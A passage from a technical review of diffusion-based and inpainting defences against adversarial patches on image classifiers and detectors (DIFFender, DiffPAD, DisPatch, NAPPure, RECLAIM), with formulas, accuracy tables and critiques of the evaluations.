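None of the three losses uses the protected classifier's prediction, so there is no obvious reason for the prompts to suit only one classifier. With Swin-S, DIFFender reached 85.9% accuracy under LaVAN and 82.4% under GDPA, both higher than with Inception-V3. Swin-S also resisted GDPA better without a defence, so not all of the difference under GDPA is due to DIFFender. Kang and colleagues found that the protection also carried over to the convolutional network ResNet-50 and the transformer ViT-B-16.

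Faces are a stricter test of the repair because face recognisers rely on small local details that many purifiers damage. Wei and colleagues tested the recogniser FaceNet on photographs from Labeled Faces in the Wild. JPEG compression alone cut accuracy on clean faces from 100% to 44.1%, while DIFFender kept it at 100% without being retuned for faces.

DIFFender raised accuracy on these faces under the GDPA attack from 56.3% to 81.1%. SAC reached 77.3% and Jedi 74.2%, so DIFFender's advantage over these older defences was smaller than its gain over no defence. Tuning the prompts mattered less than on ImageNet. Empty prompts gave 79.3%, or nine fewer correct images out of 512, and hand-written prompts did slightly worse than empty ones.

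Wei and colleagues then tested the defence on physical objects. They chose ten common kinds of object from ImageNet, computed a patch for each digitally, and stuck the printed patch on the real object in the same position. They filmed the objects from different angles and distances and tested 256 frames per condition, using only frames that the classifier could label correctly without the attack. The table gives Inception-V3's accuracy for the noise-like patches.

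| Position of the object | No defence | Jedi | DIFFender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facing the camera | 28.9% | 61.7% | 80.9% |
| Turned sideways by 15° | 34.8% | 57.8% | 76.6% |
| Turned sideways by 30° | 41.8% | 66.4% | 77.7% |
| Tilted up or down by 15° | 36.7% | 63.3% | 75.4% |
| At different distances | 35.9% | 62.1% | 73.8% |

The patches worked best when the object faced the camera. Without a defence, turning the object by 30° weakened the attack by almost 13 points, so the 77.7% in that row represents a smaller gain than the 80.9% in the first. DIFFender's accuracy stayed within about seven points across all five conditions, and it beat Jedi by at least 11 points in each. These results are less precise than results from 256 independent frames would be, because there are only ten kinds of object and many frames show the same object and patch from nearly the same position. One object that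 DIFFender repairs badly could lower a whole row by several points.

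## How does DiffPAD find a patch from restoration error, and what have later diffusion purifiers changed?

DIFFender finds a patch by comparing three pairs of rough restorations, and it works best with tuned prompts. DiffPAD, which Fu and colleagues presented at the 2025 Winter Conference on Applications of Computer Vision (WACV), needs only one restoration and no prompts. It finds and repaints the patch with the same diffusion model, which needs no further training.

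### Shrinking the image and restoring it

DiffPAD first shrinks the attacked image to a quarter of its width and height, for example from 256 by 256 pixels to 64 by 64. The diffusion model then enlarges the copy to full size, generating new detail to replace what was lost. Fu and colleagues chose this step because compressing an image makes classifiers more robust to patches, which suggests that patches are very sensitive to changes in resolution. The model learned from ordinary photographs, so a smooth sky should come back almost unchanged, while a dense, colourful pattern comes back different.

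The small copy guides the restoration at every step. The noise predictor produces an estimate x̂ of the full-size image, and DiffPAD replaces it with the image x̃ that minimises

‖y − H(x̃)‖² + η·‖x̃ − x̂‖²

where y is the small copy and H is the shrinking operation. The first term keeps x̃ consistent with the small copy, the second keeps it close to the model's estimate, and η sets the balance. An exact formula gives the answer, so the program doesn't have to search for it. It then adds noise again for the next step, and repeats this for 20 steps. Because the small copy preserves the layout of the scene, DiffPAD doesn't need DiffPure's difficult choice of a noise ratio.

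Next, DiffPAD subtracts the restored image from the attacked one, pixel by pixel. It calculates a threshold from the average error over the whole image and estimates the patch's area as the number of pixels whose difference exceeds that threshold. If 3,249 pixels exceed it, for example, DiffPAD assumes a square patch of 57 by 57 pixels. Background pixels above the threshold can offset patch pixels below it, because only the total has to be right.

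To locate the patch, DiffPAD marks the pixels again with a fixed threshold, which removes faint background errors. It slides a window of the estimated size across the image and masks the area where the window contains the most marked pixels. If the average error is low to begin with, it treats the image as clean.

For the repair, H becomes the operation that deletes the masked pixels, and y becomes the attacked image without them. The exact formula is now simple enough to apply to each pixel separately:

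x̃ = (M·y + η·x̂) / (M + η)

In this formula, M is 1 for pixels to keep and 0 for pixels in the hole, the reverse of its earlier meaning. Suppose η is 0.1, the original pixel y is 0.8 and the model's estimate x̂ is 0.2. A known pixel becomes (0.8 + 0.02)/1.1, or about 0.75, so it stays close to the original. A masked pixel becomes 0.02/0.1 = 0.2, which is the model's estimate.

The example's η of 0.1 exaggerates how much the known pixels change. With Fu and colleagues' settings and the noise schedule of Ho and colleagues, η is at most about 0.01, and the known pixel would be at least 0.79. The surroundings therefore stay almost fixed while the model fills the hole to match them.

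### What the theorem proves and what the method uses

Fu and colleagues support the area estimate with a theorem, which they adapted from the one for DiffPure. With high probability, the distance between the restored image x̂ and the clean image x satisfies

‖x̂ − x‖ ≤ c·|A| + √(e^γ − 1)·C₁ + γ·C₂

Here |A| is the number of pixels in the patch, c is the most that any of them can change, and γ is the total of β over the whole noising process. C₁ and C₂ play the same parts as in DiffPure's limit. The proof follows the earlier one, with c·|A| in place of the length of the attacker's change. Adding the distance between the attacked and clean images, which is also at most c·|A|, gives a limit on the error DiffPAD can actually measure:

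‖x̂ − x_adv‖ ≤ 2c·|A| + √(e^γ − 1)·C₁ + γ·C₂

The upper limit on the error rises linearly with the patch's area, though a large patch could still produce a small error. The linear growth comes from a loose estimate. If 2,500 pixels each change by at most 1, c·|A| is 2,500, but the Euclidean length of the whole change is at most √2,500, or 50. A tighter version of the theorem would replace the area with its square root, which for a square patch is the length of a side.

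Like DiffPure's limit, this one is far too loose to be useful. For a colour image of 256 by 256 pixels under Ho and colleagues' full noise schedule, the term with C₁ alone exceeds 95,000, but two such images with values between −1 and 1 can be at most about 890 apart. The proof also covers only a restoration that starts from the noised attacked image and doesn't use the small copy that guides DiffPAD.

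In practice, DiffPAD relies on a fitted rule. Fu and colleagues tried estimating the area directly from the restoration error, which is what the theorem would suggest, and got unsatisfactory results. They settled on a rule for the threshold instead:

τ = 0.066·E + 14.90

E is the mean squared difference between the attacked and restored images. The threshold is 21.5 when E is 100 and 28.1 when E is 200. These values appear to be on the usual 0 to 255 scale. The threshold for finding the patch's position is fixed at 9, and images with an error below 62 count as clean.

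To check the rule, Fu and colleagues used two attacks, AdvP and LaVAN, against the classifiers ConvNeXt and Swin-V2. They made 25 examples per attack, with patches covering 3%, 5% and 7% of the image at random positions. For each example, they searched for the threshold that gave the most accurate patch area. These thresholds lay roughly along a line when plotted against the errors. This is reasonable evidence for the rule under those conditions, and it doesn't depend on the theorem.

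### Accuracy against attackers who ignore DiffPAD

The table gives accuracy on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. The attackers optimised their patches against the classifier alone.

| Defence | ConvNeXt, no patch | ConvNeXt, AdvP | ConvNeXt, LaVAN | Swin-V2, no patch | Swin-V2, AdvP | Swin-V2, LaVAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.9% | 4.7% | 3.9% | 83.4% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| JPEG compression | 77.3% | 74.9% | 73.9% | 77.0% | 74.9% | 74.3% |
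| DiffPure | 76.4% | 74.3% | 74.5% | 76.9% | 75.7% | 75.3% |
| SAC | 80.6% | 79.8% | 80.0% | 81.5% | 81.1% | 80.8% |
| Jedi | 82.2% | 80.3% | 80.8% | 81.3% | 79.5% | 79.4% |
| DiffPAD | 82.3% | 82.3% | 82.2% | 81.7% | 82.1% | 81.4% |

DiffPAD has the highest accuracy of any defence in every column, but often by a small margin. For ConvNeXt, it leads Jedi by 2.0 points, or twenty photographs, under AdvP and by one photograph on clean images.

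JPEG compression alone recovers about 70 of the 78 points that DiffPAD recovers for ConvNeXt under AdvP, so these patches were evidently fragile. In Naseer and colleagues' older tests, JPEG compression was much less effective against LaVAN patches. DiffPure also scores high for a method that leaves the patch visible. A patch can look intact after purification and still have lost most of its effect, at least if the attacker didn't design it to withstand purification.

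The overlap between DiffPAD's mask and the true patch averaged between 80% and 87% across patch sizes, attacks and classifiers. For comparison, a 57-pixel window of the right size scores 84% if it is five pixels too far to one side, which leaves a five-pixel-wide strip of the patch uncovered. Accuracy stayed close to the clean level, so leftovers of this kind can't have done much harm here. However, Fu and colleagues had used the same sizes and attacks to check the threshold rule, so these scores are weak evidence of how well DiffPAD would locate unfamiliar patches.

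Locating the patch matters mainly because it lets DiffPAD keep the original pixels outside the patch. When Fu and colleagues skipped this step and gave the classifiers the whole shrunken and restored image, accuracy was between 69.5% and 72.9%, lower than with JPEG compression. Enlarging the small copy can't recover all the fine detail, and the loss affects the whole scene. Replacing the restoration formula with an older one changed accuracy by at most half a point.

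Fu and colleagues also tested the same settings on face recognition, using patches from GDPA and a diffusion model trained on faces. They show restored faces that the recogniser identified correctly, but report no accuracy figure. Dutta and Zhang's nearly invisible patches later got past both DiffPAD and DIFFender. *SuperPure* (Khalili, Park and colleagues, 2025) also purifies an image by enlarging it, but with a GAN rather than a diffusion model. It aims to stop fainter patches spread across the image as well as compact ones.

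### DisPatch repaints the whole image in two passes

*DisPatch* uses a diffusion model to defend object detectors, and doesn't assume that there is one square patch. It divides the image into a checkerboard of 32 by 32 squares. An inpainting model repaints the "white" squares using the "black" ones as context in one pass, and does the reverse in the other. The repainted squares together form a complete new version of the image.

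DisPatch then measures how much each pixel's colour has changed and smooths the map of these changes. It uses k-means clustering instead of DiffPAD's fitted threshold, sorting the values into two groups so that each value is as close as possible to its own group's average. For example, differences of 0.02, 0.04, 0.06, 0.50 and 0.58 would split into a low group averaging 0.04 and a high group averaging 0.54. DisPatch replaces the pixels in the high group with their repainted versions and keeps the other original pixels.

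K-means always returns two groups, so DisPatch replaces some pixels even in a clean image. This does limited damage because the new pixels are usually close to the originals.

With the checkerboard, the attacker's pattern can still influence the fill, unlike in a repair that deletes the whole patch first. When the model repaints a square inside the patch, it uses the four neighbouring squares as context, and these usually belong to the patch too. *DisPatch* acknowledges that patch-like patterns may remain visible in the output but reports that they no longer work as attacks.

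The size of the squares is a compromise. Each is 16 pixels wide in an image of 512 by 512 pixels, the usual size for diffusion models of this kind. Squares twice as wide can cover a small object completely, so the model may erase it. Squares half as wide leave gaps too small to provide useful context, and using them lowered the mAP of the detector YOLOv3 from 90.3% to 74.7% under one attack.

The main tests used INRIA photographs of people, with a patch on every person. The attacks were a noise-like patch, a natural-looking patch and a texture that simulates printed clothing. The table averages the scores for these attacks over three detectors. The last column comes from 873 APRICOT photographs of printed patches that make a detector report an object that isn't there, so lower values are better.

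| Defence | mAP, no patch | mAP, patches that hide people | Success rate of patches that create any false object |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.9% | 68.6% | 42.4% |
| SAC | 92.4% | 70.1% | 41.1% |
| Jedi | 94.2% | 83.4% | 33.7% |
| NutNet | 94.3% | 81.2% | 25.0% |
| PAD | 93.9% | 87.2% | 33.8% |
| DisPatch | 95.1% | 89.3% | 24.8% |

DisPatch's advantage is that it does well against both kinds of attack, although PAD and NutNet each come within about two points of it on one. PAD also had slightly higher average recall under attack than DisPatch (68.1% compared with 66.7%) and did better against the clothing texture on Faster R-CNN. The researchers repeated the hiding test with a printed 12-by-12-inch patch on a person. Indoors, the patch succeeded against YOLOv3 in 99% of frames without a defence, 39% with PAD, 24% with NutNet and 20% with DisPatch. In outdoor shadow, it succeeded in 21%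 of frames with PAD and 26% with DisPatch.

DisPatch slightly raised mAP on clean images. The diffusion model and detectors were all trained on COCO, and the researchers suggest that the diffusion model makes each image more like those in COCO. They assume that a defender can train the diffusion model and detector on the same data, which is realistic for a company that builds its own detector but less so for one that buys it.

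*T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025) shows that a defence based on reconstruction error can block the detection of most untouched signs. In its sign-reading tests, NutNet, which masks whatever its autoencoder fails to rebuild, cut the detection rate for these signs to 4%. The rate was 97% with NAPGuard, a trained patch detector. NutNet possibly did so badly because the signs looked too unlike its training images, though the tests don't establish this.

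DisPatch doesn't strictly need a diffusion model. In a small test with YOLOv3, the researchers replaced it with a masked autoencoder, a network trained to rebuild images missing most of their tiles. The mAP fell by only 1% and the average recall by 2%.

### NAPPure searches for the picture under the patch

DiffPAD and DisPatch both restore an image and look for what has changed. Nan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *NAPPure*, took a different approach. They treat the attacked image as the result of pasting an unknown patch onto an unknown picture, and search for the most plausible combination of the two. The search minimises

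‖D(x + noise) − x‖² + λ₁·s + λ₂·‖x_adv − f(x, p, a, b, s)‖²

Here x is the candidate picture and D is a diffusion model's denoiser. The function f pastes a square with pattern p and side s onto x at position (a, b).

If x looks like a natural photograph, the denoiser can remove the added noise and return something close to x, so the first term is small. The last term requires the picture and patch together to reproduce the attacked image. With only these two terms, the "patch" could cover the whole image and the picture underneath could be anything. The middle term prevents this by penalizing every extra pixel of side length. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ balance the terms, and Nan and colleagues chose them by testing combinations on attacked images.

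The search starts with the attacked image as the picture and a patch of size zero, then adjusts the picture and the patch in turn 500 times. These adjustments need gradients, but a patch's position and size change in whole pixels, so the pasting step, like a yes-or-no threshold, doesn't provide usable ones. Nan and colleagues therefore trained a separate network to approximate that step smoothly.

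They tested the method on 512 images of German traffic signs from GTSRB and 512 images of everyday objects from CIFAR-10. The images were only 32 by 32 pixels, and each patch was a 7 by 7 pixel square in the centre, covering about 5% of the image.

| Defence | GTSRB, no patch | GTSRB, patch | CIFAR-10, no patch | CIFAR-10, patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.1% | 13.7% | 96.7% | 10.7% |
| Adversarial training | 92.6% | 19.9% | 87.3% | 76.4% |
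| DiffPure | 89.3% | 46.3% | 89.3% | 69.7% |
| NAPPure | 93.6% | 74.2% | 90.4% | 76.8% |
| NAPPure, attack type unknown | 93.8% | 57.2% | 87.3% | 76.4% |

On the signs, NAPPure beat DiffPure by 28 points. On CIFAR-10, it beat adversarial training by only two images, although it also did better on clean pictures. Nan and colleagues suggest that the signs benefit more because recognising them depends on clear shapes.

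NAPPure's best results depend on knowing that the attack is a patch. The version in the last row also considers blur, distortion and faint noise, which lowered its score on the signs by 17 points. The patches in the test never varied in size or position, even though the method is designed to estimate both. Nan and colleagues describe the attacks as white-box, meaning that the attacker has full access to the model, but their attack objective includes the classifier and not the purifier. The results also don't show whether a search with this many unknowns would work on a full-size photograph.

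### Cars and robots

A driver-assistance system has to judge distances as well as recognise objects, so a repaired image can look realistic and still be unsafe. In *Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) attacked OpenPilot, a commercial driver-assistance system, by altering the part of each frame that showed the car in front. The strongest attack caused an average error of 34.5 metres in the estimated distance when the car was within 20 metres.

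Their defences included DiffPIR, a restoration method that, like DiffPAD, balances a diffusion model's estimate against the input image. They used it to repair the attacked images without first locating a patch.

Their results for simpler image processing show that a defence can introduce errors. Random changes such as resizing and padding cut the short-range error from 34.5 to 5.0 metres, but for cars 60 to 80 metres away, the average error grew from 8.5 to 21.3 metres and changed direction. Resizing alters a car's apparent size, which is probably one of the main cues to its distance. An inpainting model that repaints the back of a car at slightly the wrong size could cause a similar error.

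For robots, a repair also has to stay suitable as the arm moves and the scene changes. *RECLAIM* (Zhu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) protects a robot's vision-language-action model and uses that model's responses to choose a repair. It does not use a generative model, partly because DIFFender would need diffusion runs and prompt tuning.

RECLAIM starts with the model's attention, the weights that determine how much each part of the image contributes to the model's output. A patch tends to attract attention, but so do the robot's arm and gripper. RECLAIM calculates where the arm and gripper should appear from the joint angles, reduces the attention scores there, and treats the areas with the highest remaining scores as possible patches.

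It then tries several local edits on each suspect area, such as covering it with grey, and runs the model on each edited image. The score for an edit is

J = r + λ·ΔH / (k + |ΔH|)

where r is the fraction by which attention to the area falls. If the area held 30% of the attention before the edit and 6% after it, r is 0.8. ΔH is the drop in entropy of the model's predicted action, so an edit scores higher if it makes the model less uncertain about the next movement. The constants λ and k keep this second part from dominating.

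Useful objects attract attention too, so a high score alone does not justify a repair. A different kind of edit to the same area must also leave the model's attention to the rest of the scene nearly the same. If no edit qualifies, RECLAIM leaves the image unchanged. It also stores recent repairs and tests them again as the robot moves, because an old mask may no longer fit.

Zhu and colleagues tested RECLAIM with the model OpenVLA on 40 manipulation tasks from LIBERO, a simulated benchmark. Under an attack that pushes the robot's actions as far as possible from the correct ones, the robot never succeeded without a defence. It succeeded in 52.9% of its attempts with RECLAIM and 40.8% with a faster version of PAD. Across four kinds of patch, the robot's success rate with RECLAIM ranged from 38.3% to 54.6%. The robot completed 95% of the tasks at least once.

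## Does a realistic reconstruction help more than a plain fill?

In PAD, Jing and colleagues fill patches with black, arguing that once a defence has located the patch accurately, the fill only has to stop the patch from working. Wei and colleagues argue that the defence should try to restore what the patch hides, because the classifier may need it. Which argument applies depends on how much of the object the patch covers and how often the mask covers something other than the patch.

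### A plain fill with a perfect mask

Xu and colleagues tested PatchZero's fill separately from its masks. They gave PatchZero the exact outline of each patch and filled the area with the dataset's mean colour. Any loss of accuracy then comes from the hidden content or from the fill itself. The patches below were made with masked PGD.

| Task | Patch size | Clean images | Perfect mask, mean colour | PatchZero's own mask, mean colour |
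|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, accuracy | 2% of the area | 81.6% | 81.4% | 75.6% |
| RESISC-45, accuracy | 9% of the area | 92.9% | 87.8% | 87.5% |
| Pascal VOC, average precision | 120 by 120 pixels | 49.2% | 43.0% | 41.5% |

A perfect reconstruction would bring back the clean image, so the gap between the clean and perfect-mask columns is the most a better fill could add. On ImageNet, that gap is 0.2 points. PatchZero loses almost six points there to masking errors, so a better localiser would help far more than an inpainter. On RESISC-45, the masks were already nearly perfect, and almost all of the loss came from the blank and the image content it covered, as did most of the loss on Pascal VOC.

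An inpainter could recover only part of those losses. In one failure that Xu and colleagues show, the patch covered the main subject of a video, and the classifier confused "blow-dry hair" with "haircut" even though PatchZero had found the patch correctly. If a patch hides the tool in someone's hand, an inpainter has to guess whether to paint a hairdryer or scissors.

The larger loss on RESISC-45 is probably due largely to its larger patches, since Hayes also found that repairs with an exact mask failed more often as patches grew. The video test is too small to add much evidence. Of 202 clips, the classifier labelled 191 correctly without a patch, 185 after a perfect fill of patches covering 5% of the frame, and 188 after a perfect fill of patches covering 10%.

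### Replacing the inpainting with a blank

Wei and colleagues tested DIFFender without its inpainting step, setting the masked pixels to zero instead. Fu and colleagues ran a similar test with DiffPAD. Each cell shows accuracy with the masked area left blank, then with inpainting.

| Defence and classifier | No patch | AdvP | LaVAN | GDPA | RHDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DIFFender, Inception-V3 | 86.3% → 91.4% | 84.0% → 88.3% | 66.8% → 71.9% | 69.5% → 75.0% | 48.0% → 53.5% |
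| DIFFender, Swin-S | 88.7% → 93.8% | 92.2% → 94.5% | 81.8% → 85.9% | 78.9% → 82.4% | 69.1% → 70.3% |
| DiffPAD, ConvNeXt | – | 80.7% → 82.3% | 80.1% → 82.2% | – | – |
| DiffPAD, Swin-V2 | – | 81.2% → 82.1% | 82.1% → 81.4% | – | – |

Under attack, inpainting raised accuracy by 1.2 to 5.5 points in DIFFender, while in DiffPAD its effect ranged from a loss of 0.7 points to a gain of 2.1. These effects are small compared with the gains from removing the patch. With ConvNeXt under AdvP, for example, deleting the patch raised accuracy from 4.7% to 80.7%. Inpainting added only 1.6 points more, but this closed half of the remaining gap to the undefended classifier's accuracy on clean images.

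The result for clean images is the most informative about why inpainting helps. These images contain no patch, so everything DIFFender masks is a false alarm. Blanking those areas made Inception-V3 mislabel 13.7% of the images, and repainting them reduced this to 8.6%, a difference of 26 images out of 512. The falsely masked areas are often ordinary background, which inpainting can predict well from the surroundings, so repainting them does little harm.

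False alarms may also account for much of the gain on attacked images, because DIFFender can mask ordinary areas there and its masks deliberately extend beyond the patch. For Inception-V3, inpainting added about as much under attack (4.3 to 5.5 points) as it did without a patch (5.1). The test doesn't show how much of the gain came from restoring what the patch hid and how much from restoring what the mask covered by mistake. Wei and colleagues suggest that inpainting also helped against AdvP and LaVAN, attacks they had adapted to the defence, because the randomness of the longer diffusion process makes it harder to attack.

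DiffPAD had less damage to repair because it masks only a single square and leaves an image unchanged if the restoration error is low. Fu and colleagues show clean photographs in which it wrongly found a small patch, and the repainted areas look almost identical to the originals.

However, repainting doesn't make up for a mask that covers too much. *DisPatch* measured how much three defences changed the parts of INRIA photographs outside the patch. On a scale from 0 to 1, the mean squared error was 0.0066 for PAD, which fills the masked area with black, 0.0024 for DisPatch, which repaints it, and 0.0011 for NutNet, which fills it with flat grey but presumably masks less of the background.

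### Do blanks harm convolutional networks more?

Fu and colleagues found that Jedi, which inpaints, was the second-best defence for ConvNeXt, while SAC, which leaves a black area, was second-best for Swin-V2. They suggest that a transformer can compensate for the blacked-out area with information from the rest of the image, whereas a convolutional network relies more on local detail.

SAC and Jedi also produce different masks, so comparing them is a poor test of this idea. The experiments with DIFFender and DiffPAD test it better because they change only the fill. In all six comparisons under attack, the convolutional network gained more from inpainting than the transformer did. The average gain with DIFFender was 5.1 points for Inception-V3 and 2.8 for Swin-S.

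But Swin-S also made fewer mistakes with the blank fill, so inpainting had fewer to correct. Under AdvP, inpainting removed 27% of Inception-V3's errors and 29% of Swin-S's. Under LaVAN, it removed 15% and 23%. It removed a larger share of Inception-V3's errors only under RHDE and, by a tiny margin, GDPA. On clean images, both classifiers gained 5.1 points.

The perfect-mask test is also evidence against the idea that convolutional networks in general handle blank fills badly. Its ImageNet classifier was a ResNet-50, which is convolutional, and a mean-coloured blank over 2% of the image barely affected it. The DiffPAD results fit the idea better, but they cover only two classifiers and differ by at most 21 photographs in 1,000, so they can't establish a rule about either classifier's family.

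### Closeness to the original image

Researchers often measure a repair by its peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which compares the repaired image with the clean original. For pixel values between 0 and 1, it is

PSNR = 10·log₁₀(1 / MSE)

where MSE is the average squared difference between the two images. The unit is the decibel (dB), and higher is better. An MSE of 0.01 gives 20 dB, and one of 0.001 gives 30 dB. Fu and colleagues measured PSNR under AdvP patches made for ConvNeXt, and their accuracy figures for the same attack show how loosely the two are related.

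| Image given to ConvNeXt | PSNR | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Patch left in | 21.25 dB | 4.7% |
| Repaired by SAC | 19.63 dB | 79.8% |
| Repaired by Jedi | 22.77 dB | 80.3% |
| Repaired by DiffPAD | 26.38 dB | 82.3% |

SAC raised accuracy by 75 points, even though its output was less like the original images than the patched images were. Black is far from most pixel values in a photograph. If the original pixels are all mid-grey (0.5), replacing them with random noise spread evenly between 0 and 1 gives an average squared error of about 0.08, while replacing them with black gives 0.25. The noise has a third of the error, but it does far more harm if an attacker has optimised it. SAC may also have blacked out some real content, which would lower its PSNR further.

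DiffPAD's average squared error was less than a quarter of SAC's, but its accuracy was only 2.5 points higher. The PSNR ranking was the same for Swin-V2 and for LaVAN patches, and SAC always scored below the untreated image. PSNR is therefore useful for judging how well a defence restores a picture for human viewers, but it is a poor guide to whether the defence works.

### Leftover borders, seams and blanks

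The simplest artefact is a strip of the patch that the mask missed. Xu and colleagues found that PatchZero sometimes left adversarial pixels at the border even though it widened its masks. In one clip, the leftover pixels were enough to make the classifier confuse tai chi with playing with a yo-yo.

Inpainting can also leave a seam. *Aligned Stable Inpainting* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem in Stable Diffusion, the model behind DIFFender, and in the newer image generator FLUX. Both models compress an image before working on it, and the colours shift slightly when they turn the result back into pixels. The shift is hard to notice when the model generates a whole picture, because it is the same everywhere. In an inpainted picture, the new pixels sit next to untouched originals, so the shift shows up as a smear or a change of brightness along the edge of the mask.

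Wang and colleagues reduced these seams by retraining the part of the model that produces the pixels on images with deliberately altered colours. They didn't test how seams affect a classifier or detector. DiffPAD should avoid this cause of seams because its diffusion model works on pixels directly.

A blank can be a more serious artefact for a detector, which may report it as an object. *DisPatch* describes both Faster R-CNN and SSD doing this with the black areas left by PAD. In the APRICOT photographs of printed patches, the patches caused SSD to report a false object in 31.5% of photographs without a defence and in 43.7% with SAC. COCO's categories include televisions and laptops, so a black rectangle may look like a switched-off screen.

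This is evidence against black fills, but not against plain fills in general. NutNet's grey fill reduced the rate on SSD to 17.8%, almost as low as the 17.1% that DisPatch got by repainting. On Faster R-CNN the rates were 33.8% for NutNet and 32.7% for DisPatch, and on RetinaNet the grey fill was slightly better, at 23.3% against 24.7%. The defences also differ in their masks, so the colour of the fill may not be the only reason that NutNet did so much better than SAC.

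### Invented and erased objects

A generative model can also add objects that were never in the scene. In a test by Wang and colleagues on 2,000 images, people judged that Stable Diffusion had added an unsupported object in 274 cases, even with the prompt "background", and FLUX in 27. A vision-language model used as a judge flagged more cases, 675 for Stable Diffusion and 72 for FLUX. The masks covered 20% to 80% of each image, far more than most adversarial patches do, so these rates probably overstate the risk for a patch defence.

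Wang and colleagues give three likely reasons why inpainting models paint new objects into the masked area. The models train on images with random areas hidden and a caption for the whole picture, so they learn to paint objects that the caption may not mention. Clues outside the mask, such as a shadow or similar objects nearby, can lead the model to paint another object. The model may also rely too much on what photographs usually contain.

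The inpainter may need to repaint a person from a clue such as a shadow if the patch covers a pedestrian, but not if the patch lies on an empty road. When the patch hides the whole object, the inpainter cannot reliably distinguish the two cases.

To reduce the number of objects the models invented, Wang and colleagues guided them with a masked autoencoder, whose blurry estimate averages over the plausible contents of the hole. An object that the surroundings don't support mostly disappears from this average. The guidance reduced the number of invented objects that people counted from 274 to 87 for Stable Diffusion and from 27 to 5 for FLUX.

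Their judges looked at the images directly, so the counts don't show how often a detector would report the invented objects. The APRICOT results give only indirect evidence of that, because any false object that overlaps the patch's location counts as a successful attack, whether it comes from leftover adversarial pixels or from the inpainter. If DisPatch's diffusion model often invented convincing objects there, it should have done clearly worse than NutNet's grey fill, but it didn't.

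DisPatch provides more direct evidence that repainting can damage real objects and harm detection, even when it doesn't replace one object with another. Doubling the width of its checkerboard squares badly degraded a snowboarder's head, feet and snowboard in the regenerated image, and lowered mAP on clean photographs by 0.5 to 1.5 points across three detectors. Halving the width left a visible checkerboard pattern and lowered clean mAP by 5.9 to 10.4 points.

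### Repainting infrared images

The clearest case of a harmful repair comes from infrared images, which record heat instead of colour. Wei and colleagues chose 128 street images in which the detector YOLOv3 found the pedestrians with high confidence. After they ran the unadapted DIFFender on these unattacked images, YOLOv3 missed people in 42.2% of them.

Stable Diffusion was trained mostly on colour photographs, so it could add colourful content to a grey infrared image. Infrared images also have less texture, which changes what a patch looks like. Attackers typically use heat-insulating material, which appears as spots or blocks of unusual temperature. Of the two attacks tested, Adversarial Infrared Patches (AIP) optimises the shape and position of such patches, and Unified Adversarial Patch (UAP) makes a patch that works in both infrared and visible light.

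To adapt DIFFender to infrared images, Wei and colleagues first trained an "infrared token", a list of 768 numbers that acts like a new word in the prompt. They put the token into phrases such as "a picture in the style of [token]" and adjusted its numbers to help Stable Diffusion predict the noise in ten infrared images as accurately as possible. They then added the trained token to both of DIFFender's prompts and tuned the rest of each prompt on eight attacked infrared images.

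This tuning used two extra losses. The temperature loss is

L_TNC = 0.4·L_uniform + 0.6·L_detail

L_uniform is the average of how much the brightness varies in a small window around each pixel. This penalises the uneven spots that a patch leaves, but by itself it would also reward erasing a warm person from a cool background. L_detail is meant to prevent this by comparing the structure of the repaired and clean images. As published, L_detail is a similarity score, so minimising it would make the images less alike. The program presumably subtracts the score or uses one minus it.

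The edge loss compares outlines, which carry much of the information in an infrared image. An edge detector marks the edge pixels in the clean and repaired images, and the program calculates the Dice loss between the two maps:

1 − 2·(edge pixels in both maps) / (total edge pixels in the two maps)

If each map has 100 edge pixels and they share 80, the loss is 1 − 160/200, or 0.2. A second Dice loss compares the non-edge pixels in the same way. The edge loss has a weight of 0.7 and the non-edge loss has a weight of 0.3.

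The next table gives the share of images in which YOLOv3 missed the person, so lower is better.

| Version of DIFFender | No patch | AIP | UAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 0.0% | 84.4% | 89.1% |
| Unadapted | 42.2% | 47.7% | 24.2% |
| Both losses, no infrared token | 22.7% | 27.3% | 24.2% |
| Both losses, token for localisation only | 19.5% | 20.3% | 21.9% |
| Both losses, token for repainting only | 14.8% | 18.0% | 15.6% |
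| Token, neither new loss | 25.0% | 28.9% | 24.2% |
| Token, edge loss only | 18.0% | 21.9% | 18.0% |
| Token, temperature loss only | 4.7% | 23.4% | 21.9% |
| Fully adapted | 7.0% | 14.8% | 10.2% |

The token helped more in repainting than in localisation, which supports the explanation that colourful repairs were part of the problem. The temperature loss prevented most of the damage to clean images, and the edge loss helped more against the attacks. Adding the edge loss to the temperature loss slightly increased the misses on clean images, from six images to nine.

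Oddly, the unadapted repainting did more harm to clean images than to images with a UAP patch. A patch may have drawn the mask away from the person, as seems to have happened with Digital Watermarking on ImageNet. Wei and colleagues didn't test a plain grey fill on infrared images, so one might have done less damage than the unadapted repainting.

With Faster R-CNN, the full adaptation also cut the attack success rate, from 86.7% to 17.2% for AIP and from 78.1% to 19.5% for UAP. It made the detector miss people in 5.5% of clean images. With the best of the five competing defences, both attacks still succeeded 47.7% of the time, but none of the five was designed for infrared patches.

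In a physical test with UAP patches on people facing the camera, the attack succeeded against YOLOv3 in 76.6% of cases without a defence and 19.5% with DIFFender. At an angle of 30 degrees, the success rate fell to 53.9% without the defence but rose to 28.9% with it. Some of the detector's misses with DIFFender may come from the repainting itself, since the adapted DIFFender still caused the detector to miss some people who wore no patch.

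## What happens with large, multiple or natural-looking patches?

Most tests of these defences use one compact patch that covers a few per cent of the image. Real attackers can also use a patch large enough to hide most of the object, spread the attack over several patches, or choose a pattern that looks like an ordinary picture.

### Larger patches

Wei and colleagues attacked Inception-V3 with AdvP patches of five sizes, using only images that it labelled correctly without a patch.

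| Patch size (share of image) | No defence | Jedi | SAC | DIFFender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 64.3% | 61.7% | 81.8% | 86.1% |
| 1% | 50.8% | 56.4% | 83.8% | 87.3% |
| 5% | 0.0% | 67.6% | 84.2% | 88.3% |
| 10% | 0.0% | 42.2% | 60.9% | 70.5% |
| 15% | 0.0% | 33.8% | 34.8% | 56.6% |

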